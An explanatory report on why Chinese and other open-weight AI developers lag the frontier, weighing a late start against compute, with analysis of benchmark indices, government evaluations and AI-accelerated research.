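# Why late-starting AI developers trail the frontier: when training began versus how much compute is used

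## What it means for an AI developer to lag, and how the explanations differ

Large language models are AI systems trained on very large collections of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have usually released the most capable ones. Other developers, including Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, have tended to reach the same level some months later, and observers disagree about why. The followers may have started later and still be learning what the leaders already know, or they may have fewer of the specialised chips that training requires. Both factors may also matter less than the quality of a developer's engineering and how easily it can copy others' work.

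### From raw text to a released model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages. After collecting and cleaning the data, a developer begins pretraining. The model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

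The pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant. To turn it into one, the developer post-trains it, first on selected examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier to run at scale. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025, improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, rather than from larger models alone.

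The last step is release, which is a business decision. Some developers publish the model's parameters for anyone to download (an open-weight model), while others keep them private and sell access (a closed model). A developer may also hold a finished model back.

Distillation is a post-training technique that matters a good deal for understanding lag. It means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which may be a competitor's model or the developer's own. In its paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

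### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For language models there is a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the six. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so the total is two times three.

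The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which here is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 49 billion of them on any given token. The formula should include only these active parameters, so pretraining on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 130 times as much as in the Commission's example. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give a figure 33 times too high.

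The calculation is much less reliable for closed models because their developers rarely publish N or D. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but labels the estimate "speculative", which it uses to mean that the true figure could plausibly be 31 times higher or lower. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls well within that range, which is about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Claims about how many times more compute one developer used than another often rest on estimates like this.

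Compute totals also depend on what is counted. The European Commission leaves out exploratory research and the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. That may be sensible for regulation, but it understates the compute behind a distilled model, which can owe much of its ability to its teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. A developer can therefore be short of training compute, the amount used to train one model, or of R&D compute, which also includes experiments and models that are never released.

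The same amount of training compute does not always produce the same capability. Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by compute efficiency. Efficiency tends to rise across the whole field as methods spread, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated from 809 models that reaching the same score on one broad test of knowledge and reasoning took 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024. By that estimate, 10^24 FLOP in late 2024 was equivalent to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in early 2023.

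### The frontier, the lag and the gap

The frontier is the highest capability any publicly released model has reached by a given date. A developer's lag is the number of months it takes to reach a level the frontier has already reached. The capability gap is the difference between the frontier's score and the developer's on the same day. Epoch AI measures both lag and gap on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single scale. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the closed frontier.

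A shrinking lag in months does not always mean that a follower is catching up in ability, because the lag also depends on how fast the frontier advances. If the frontier rises by one point a month, a follower that stays six points below it lags by six months. If the frontier then speeds up to two points a month and the follower keeps pace, the lag soon falls to three months, although the follower is still six points behind.

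The lag also varies by skill. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Because the frontier includes only released models, it can understate what the leaders have. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), said in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that American companies have many unreleased models, so the true gap may be growing even where public scores suggest otherwise. He may well be right, but outsiders can't measure the gap with unreleased models.

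### Four meanings of "start date"

A company's founding date is the easiest start date to look up and often the least informative. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) points out that former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, so some of its people had experience with the work before the company existed. The same is true of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, two later startups run by former OpenAI leaders. For a company like Google or Alibaba, the founding date makes the start look too early, since both existed long before language models did.

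A better date is the start of a developer's first large training run for a language model. Companies seldom announce this date, so the first release is a usable substitute, although it comes at least several months later.

A reorganisation can also make a developer's start date unclear. Afterwards, the company may have new leaders, new researchers and a new training programme, and it is not obvious how much of the old experience survives. Meta released language models for years before it staffed a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a large hiring spree, so whether it counts as an early or late starter depends on which date is used.

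The fourth meaning concerns a single model rather than a company, and this kind of lateness can help. A contributor to *Things that confuse me about the current AI market*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer who starts a large training run slightly after its rivals can use research that came out in the meantime. The contributor thinks this is a significant part of why latecomers' models of GPT-4's size slightly surpassed GPT-4. The advantage lasts only until the leaders start their next run, and it is not evidence that a company's late entry is harmless.

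### Late, small, or something else

The late-start explanation is that newcomers trail because they have trained fewer models, and that money can speed up this process only so far. Training a frontier model takes data pipelines, software that reliably runs thousands of chips together, and people who have seen runs fail. Developers acquire much of this by training one model after another, and each round takes months.

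**Training at smaller scale.** More compute makes better models, so a developer with less of it reaches a given level of capability later, once improved methods have lowered the compute required to an amount it has. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without access to large amounts of compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier.

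Two developers with the same history and the same chips can still get different results, because one has better data, better researchers or better judgement about what to try. A follower can also copy a leader by reimplementing its published ideas or distilling its models. Copying can shorten a lag caused by a late start or scarce chips, but copying alone won't put a developer ahead.

Epoch AI observes that a developer who understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need to train a model with it, which might take three months. We therefore don't need a late start or a difference in compute to explain a lag of about that length.

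### Why the explanations are hard to separate

The developers that started early are mostly the ones with the most compute. Axios reports that competing at the frontier requires massive compute, access to data and tolerance for long losses, and that these conditions favour incumbents. An early start brings customers, revenue and investors, and those pay for chips. In a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. That is roughly ninety times the earlier annual rate, so a newcomer that matched Anthropic's 2023 spending would still be far behind.

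A late start can itself be the reason a developer has little compute. The company then trails both because it lacks chips and because it came late. Asking whether a late starter would still trail if it had as much compute as the leaders is more useful than arguing over which cause is the "real" one. Any lag that remained would be due to lateness itself (or skill), and the rest would be due to having less compute.

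Skill is hard to separate from both compute and an early start. A developer with more money can hire researchers as well as buy chips. Epoch AI estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Much of what looks like talent may also be experience. Mertens and colleagues include a term for each major developer's efficiency in their statistical model, but such a term captures every lasting difference between companies, including whatever a company learned by starting early. Better models can also lead to more compute, because a company with an excellent model can raise money for it more easily.

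Some developers get or fail to get compute for reasons that have little to do with when they began, which weakens the correlation between start date and compute. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) contrasts the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic built over years with the scale and resources that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg can bring from their other businesses. In China, US export controls limit the supply of advanced chips to both old and new developers.

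### What depends on the answer

If a developer lags because it started late, the lag could persist even after it has bought as many chips as the leaders. The lag might fade as the developer gains experience, but the pace would depend on how quickly it completes successive training runs, not on how quickly chips arrive. If a developer lags because it uses less compute, the lag should shrink when it buys more chips and grow when someone withholds them.

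Export controls are meant to limit Chinese developers' compute, so their effect depends on why those developers lag. If the main cause is having less compute, tightening the controls should lengthen the lag, and Epoch AI thinks the compute gap could widen in the near term as American companies build data centres with millions of chips. If the main cause is starting late, controls matter less, and Chinese developers should draw closer as they gain experience. If followers keep up mainly by copying, the leaders' most effective defence might be to keep their best models to themselves or to selected customers.

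Sorting developers by start date and by compute gives four combinations. The table shows what we would expect in each if start date alone, or compute alone, determined how far a developer lags.

| Start | Compute | If lateness causes the lag | If scale causes the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Much | At or near the frontier | At or near the frontier |
| Early | Little | Near the frontier | Well behind |
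| Late | Much | Well behind, despite the chips | Near the frontier once the chips are in use |
| Late | Little | Well behind | Well behind |

The most common kinds of developer are early starters with a lot of compute and late starters with little, and both explanations fit them equally well. Late starters with a lot of compute and early starters with little help tell the explanations apart. If developers differ in skill, those with the same combination of start date and compute would vary widely in how far they trail the frontier. If copying is effective, late starters with little compute would be closer to the frontier than either explanation predicts.

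The sorting is rough. "Much" compute is relative to what the leaders use at the time, since a compute budget that was enormous in 2023 is modest now. Developers also change rows as they buy chips or lose access to them. These changes are better evidence than a comparison between two companies, because the developer's start date stays fixed while its compute changes. However, a new data centre cannot affect the lag until a model trained there is released.

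## How the lag is measured in months, and how large it is

Estimates of how far the best Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier range from a few weeks to about ten months. The lag differs between models and between skills, but a good part of the spread comes from the choice of tests and the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Analysts can't observe a lag in months directly, so they put models from different years on one scale and then look up when the frontier passed a follower's score.

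### Putting different tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two. At first nearly every model fails, and later nearly every model passes. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may therefore have no useful test in common. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, gets round this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark along with the capability of each model. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and rests on one equation:

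score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a hard one a difficulty of 2, both with α = 3. Model X takes only the easy benchmark and scores 82%, which implies a capability of 1.5. Model Y takes only the hard benchmark and also scores 82%, which implies a capability of 2.5. The two models can be compared without a shared benchmark because other models took both, and their results can be used to estimate how much harder the second one is.

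Nobody knows the difficulties in advance. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched by computer for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to link the benchmarks together. Only the difference between C and D affects a score, so the scale has no natural zero. Its unit is also arbitrary, and the researchers have to choose both. Epoch AI's published index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at exactly 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at exactly 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the difference between them.

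The calculation does not use release dates or training compute. This matters because a scale that assumed steady progress could not be evidence of how fast the frontier moves.

However, a single number doesn't show what a model is especially good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A follower's model that is strong in mathematics but weak at long software tasks can have the same ECI as an all-rounder. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, and probably overestimated, because few models do well on them yet.

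### From points to months

Converting a gap in points into a lag in months requires knowing how fast the frontier advances. Using scores it collected on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Frontier models without this ability had gained 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024, so its timing is less certain than the fact that it happened.

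The lag is the gap divided by the speed. At 14 points a year, a follower 8 points behind is 8/14 of a year behind, or about seven months. At 6 points a year, the same gap would be a lag of 16 months.

Actual releases are less tidy than this. The table below uses Epoch AI's September 2026 scores for five models, each the best Chinese model on the index when it came out. The last column shows the months since the frontier first passed that model's score. The Kimi models are from Moonshot, a Beijing company.

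| Model | Release | Points behind the frontier | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 3.0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 7.6 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4 |

DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-R1 trailed the frontier by the same number of points, but their lags differ by 13 months. The frontier hardly moved in the year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so DeepSeek-V2 was still approaching a level that was 14 months old, even though the best American model was barely better. R1 came out five weeks after OpenAI's o1 passed R1's score. Kimi K2.6 trailed by more than twice as many points as either of them, with a lag of five months. A single release is a poor guide to the typical lag, so most estimates average over many days or many test results.

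The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The frontier passed the low end in December 2025 and the high end in April 2026, so the interval corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months.

A model's lag is also smallest on the day it comes out. The Chinese lag grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model replaces Kimi K3. By 1 September 2026 it had reached six months. The gap in points had not changed, because no American developer had beaten the June frontier model, Claude Fable 5.

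### Why an 8-point gap became four months

Dividing an 8-point gap by the monthly rate of progress gives a lag of seven months, but Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models in early 2026 was four months. Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when one model has matched another.

Because scores have errors, Epoch AI can count an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older frontier model even if its score is lower. It redraws its benchmark results at random many times, repeating some and omitting others, and recalculates every model's ECI each time. The open-weight model qualifies if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of these redraws. For each day, Epoch AI then finds the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better than the best open-weight model, and counts the days since.

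Kimi K2.6 is a good example of the effect. Its score of 151.0 beat GPT-5 Pro's 150.3 but not Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, five months before K2.6. If K2.6 came out ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the redraws, the lag would instead be measured from 11 December, when OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5.2 Pro, and would shrink to a little over four months.

When Epoch AI required the follower's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. That is close to the seven months given by simple division, which assumes that the frontier advances smoothly, although it moves in jumps.

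The lenient rule is useful for finding how large a lag can be proved from the data. But the lag it gives is too low as a best estimate, because the rule counts a follower as matching any model that it isn't clearly worse than. Six months is a better central estimate from the same data.

### Long-run averages

Epoch AI also found that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. It treated models within one ECI point of each other as equal. The scores it used stop at about the end of 2025, so the average leaves out Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3.

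The four-month minimum probably differs from the one month in the table for DeepSeek-R1 because the two figures count from different releases. R1 outscored o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months before R1, but the frontier moved past R1's score only with o1, released one month before R1. Either starting date is reasonable, but counting from the release of the last model a follower has matched always gives the longer lag.

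For open-weight models from all countries, Epoch AI in October 2025 estimated an average lag of 3.5 months since 2023, which it rounds to three, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. This lag is much shorter than the Chinese one partly because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for part of 2024. Since then, Chinese developers have made nearly all the leading open-weight models, so the two comparisons now mostly cover the same models.

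Epoch AI found a gap of four months for January to May 2026, which it describes as slightly larger than before. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because four months is well inside the interval for the earlier October figure, and Epoch AI had also changed its method. The October figure averages the gap over capability levels, while the later one averages it over days.

### Public tests and private tests

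A developer can look up the questions in a public benchmark, then train on similar tasks or choose the model version that scores best. Either will raise the benchmark score more than it raises general ability. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for because their questions are unpublished.

A 2026 analysis measured the lag on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model crossed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such data points, the analysts found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. On both kinds,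 the lag was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since.

The public and private results come from different benchmarks, so their agreement on the trend is some reason to believe it. The size of the lag is harder to interpret, because all three benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning tests are private, and the lag on these is especially long. Followers may be weaker at reasoning, in which case privacy doesn't fully explain the longer lag.

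Several other things could lengthen the measured lag on private tests:

- The first model across a threshold is often one that had a lucky run, and testers usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances to be lucky.
- OpenAI had some access to one of the "private" mathematics benchmarks, FrontierMath.
- People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer, and use a third-party hosting company for its model instead. Some of these hosts run the models with faults that lower their scores.

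Eight to ten months is therefore probably a little high as a measure of underlying ability, and four to six months is probably too low, because the lower estimate comes from tests that followers have had the chance to prepare for.

### The US government's eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of tests therefore changed the model's estimated lag by about six months.

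CAISI's method resembles the ECI but works with individual questions. Each question has a difficulty, each model has a capability, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two. CAISI expresses capability as a rating on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating was 800, against 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high.

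How far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro looks depends heavily on the test:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
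| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

PortBench and this version of ARC-AGI-2 are not public. The mathematics and science tests are public, but every model scores above 90% on them, which leaves little room for a gap to appear.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticizes CAISI's result, pointing out that the agency probably has a political agenda of its own. The article also contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which shows it staying roughly constant. This second objection concerns the trend, and a steady gap is still compatible with a lag of eight months.

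The weighting is another weakness. CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro it measures two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, with a single test each. Those two tests therefore make up two fifths of the total, and after allowing for difficulty, they show the largest or nearly the largest gaps in the table between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. CAISI also ran only a sample of the hacking tasks on DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated the rest.

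In CAISI's favour, it committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also ran the model on its own servers and checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score, so faulty hosting is an unlikely explanation. More importantly, Epoch AI, a separate organisation using different tests, gives DeepSeek V4 Pro an ECI of 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150. That also puts the model about eight months behind, which a political motive at CAISI can't explain.

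The eight-month figure can mislead if it is applied to China as a whole. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but on the ECI, Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored slightly higher and was only five months behind.

CAISI's next estimate of the lag was lower, at six months. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model, released in June, as similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. However, the July results list no abstract-reasoning test, so part of the apparent improvement may come from dropping a subject in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly. The developer's results also differed from CAISI's again. Z.ai placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

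The same report shows that scores are sensitive to the set-up. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on those tests.

### Hacking skills, and the dispute over Kimi K3

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag on cyber tasks alone. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

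The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each needing a specific skill such as breaking a cipher or finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 performed like the best models released four months earlier. AISI also uses simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack on one of these networks takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

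AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may slightly underestimate them. Even so, the pattern fits CAISI's finding that Chinese models do worst on tasks they could not easily have prepared for.

Kimi K3 produced the year's widest disagreement over the size of the lag. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports the view of Ryan Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, that K3 overturned the conventional wisdom that the lag was six to eight months. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had released Fable 5 five weeks before K3, so this ranking implies a lag of about five weeks, compared with over four months on the ECI.

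K3 did much worse in its first government tests, which UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran jointly on hacking tasks. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in 20 on average. In the 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, well behind the best American models at step 28.5 but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11.

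K3's benchmark scores are exceptionally strong, but Jack Clark suspects in his newsletter (*Import AI 465*) that Moonshot tuned the model to the benchmarks and that this weakened its performance elsewhere. That would explain the contrast, and the joint tests are consistent with it, but they don't establish it, since K3 could simply be weak at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary, and they base their overall cyber rating for K3 on ExploitBench alone. The five-week figure is not a credible estimate of K3's general lag, but the hacking results don't show that K3 is just as far behind at everything.

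### What release dates leave out

Every estimate so far compares released models. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that a model needs enough public test results to have an ECI. In CAISI's July results, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, against 41% for GPT-5.5, the next best model listed. Mythos Preview has no score in Epoch AI's September data, so a lag measured only from models with an ECI would miss that advance.

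The delay between finishing a model and releasing it also complicates the measurement. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. A follower that matched o3 would have a lag almost four months longer if measured from the announcement, though the released version may have differed from the announced one. Public release dates make followers look closer than they are in development if leaders spend longer testing before release, and further behind if followers wait longer. There are no public data on when most developers finish training, so this error can't be properly corrected.

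All the estimates also measure the lag in hindsight, by how old the frontier's level was when a follower reached it. Nobody can measure how long followers will take to reach today's frontier until they reach it, and if the lag is growing, the past figure will be too low as a forecast. AISI says its own finding, that GLM-5.2 caught up with models from February 2026 or earlier, does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the larger jumps in cyber capability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

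### Which figure to use

The most defensible estimate is that the best Chinese or open-weight models in 2026 trail the frontier by six to eight months in overall ability. Epoch AI's stricter rule gives six months, CAISI gives six and eight for two models, and the middle ground between public and private tests is about seven. Four or five months is reasonable for work that resembles public benchmarks, or for the weeks just after a strong release such as Kimi K3. Eight to ten months is more realistic for long or unfamiliar tasks. All of these figures would be higher if they included the leaders' unreleased models.

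The range describes lags up to the summer of 2026, and the scores behind it will soon be out of date. If Epoch AI's trend line continues, the frontier will be at about 169 points in early December. To be six months behind at that point, a developer would need a score of about 162, five points more than Kimi K3 had in July.

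## The case that a late start causes the lag

If two developers improve at the same speed but one began earlier, the later one stays some months behind. This simple version of the late-start explanation fits a lag that has lasted since 2023, but it doesn't explain why the later developer can't catch up by spending more. One reason is that some steps in making a model take months or years almost regardless of budget. The leaders have also begun using their models to help build the next ones, which could make an early lead grow.

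### Building a data centre takes years

Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to get from planning a new model to deploying it, depending on how much compute the developer needs:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
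| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, though it thinks four months is also plausible.

A newcomer that needs its own data centre therefore waits one to two years for its first frontier-scale model, even with unlimited money. The frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, or 14 to 28 points over that wait. By comparison, GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The leaders keep advancing during the wait because the data centres they ordered earlier are opening.

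However, a determined company can build much faster than this. xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. A newcomer can also start on rented chips. Epoch AI says these are enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP, roughly the scale of DeepSeek-V3.

Long lead times also slow the leaders down. In 2025, OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, a pace that would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035 after accounting for lengthening lead times. If the leaders have to wait years for new chip factories, followers get time to catch up.

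Construction time makes a latecomer lag only by keeping it short of chips, so it can't explain why a company would still trail once its data centre is running.

### What a developer accumulates

A developer with enough chips still has to learn how to use them. Each training run takes months, and its results affect what the developer tries next. The leaders now get through this cycle quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. A follower that completes a comparable run only twice a year has far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

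Anthropic clearly believes that its know-how is valuable to competitors. The evaluation group METR studied the company's internal research in autumn 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing this evidence risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

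This only partly supports the late-start view. If a written account could speed up a competitor, then the competitor lacks information, which it could also get by hiring someone who has it. Practical experience that each company must build up for itself would be a more lasting advantage, and Anthropic would have less reason to hide it.

Reinforcement-learning environments are harder to acquire quickly. Each one consists of a practice task, the software the model works in, and a way to check the result. Developers need a great many, and people still do much of the work of making them. Users' requests also help by showing developers where their models fail. A company with few users sees fewer of these failures, although it can buy environments from specialist suppliers.

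Revenue may be the most powerful advantage that accumulates over time. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, argues that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. He calculates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 when he wrote. But starting first did not give OpenAI the fastest growth. Its revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, while that of the younger Anthropic had been growing tenfold.

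### When models help build their successors

A lead could also compound through research. If the best models make researchers more productive, the company that has those models builds the next ones sooner.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence that this has begun. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their main conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. By October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

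The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

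The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate how much the models have improved. Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR considers those answers very weak evidence.

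OpenAI has published figures on the work its agents do. An agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer by itself, over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, reports how often agents completed research tasks without help:

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

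Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. In separate questions, OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or staff they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of staff.

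OpenAI's use of agents has grown far more than its pace of progress seems to have. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), reports that daily agent activity per researcher rose elevenfold, from half a working day to 5.7 working days. By OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about a sixth more than Epoch AI's figure of 14. People still supplied most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that AI handles real research work much worse than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing.

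Even if the acceleration is as large as METR thinks, it doesn't necessarily lengthen the lag in months. Suppose the leader gains one point a month and a follower is six points, or six months, behind. The leader's models then become good enough to double its speed. Six months later the follower reaches the same level and doubles its speed too. By then the leader is 12 points ahead but gaining two points a month, so the follower is still six months behind. The lag stays the same because the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, six months later.

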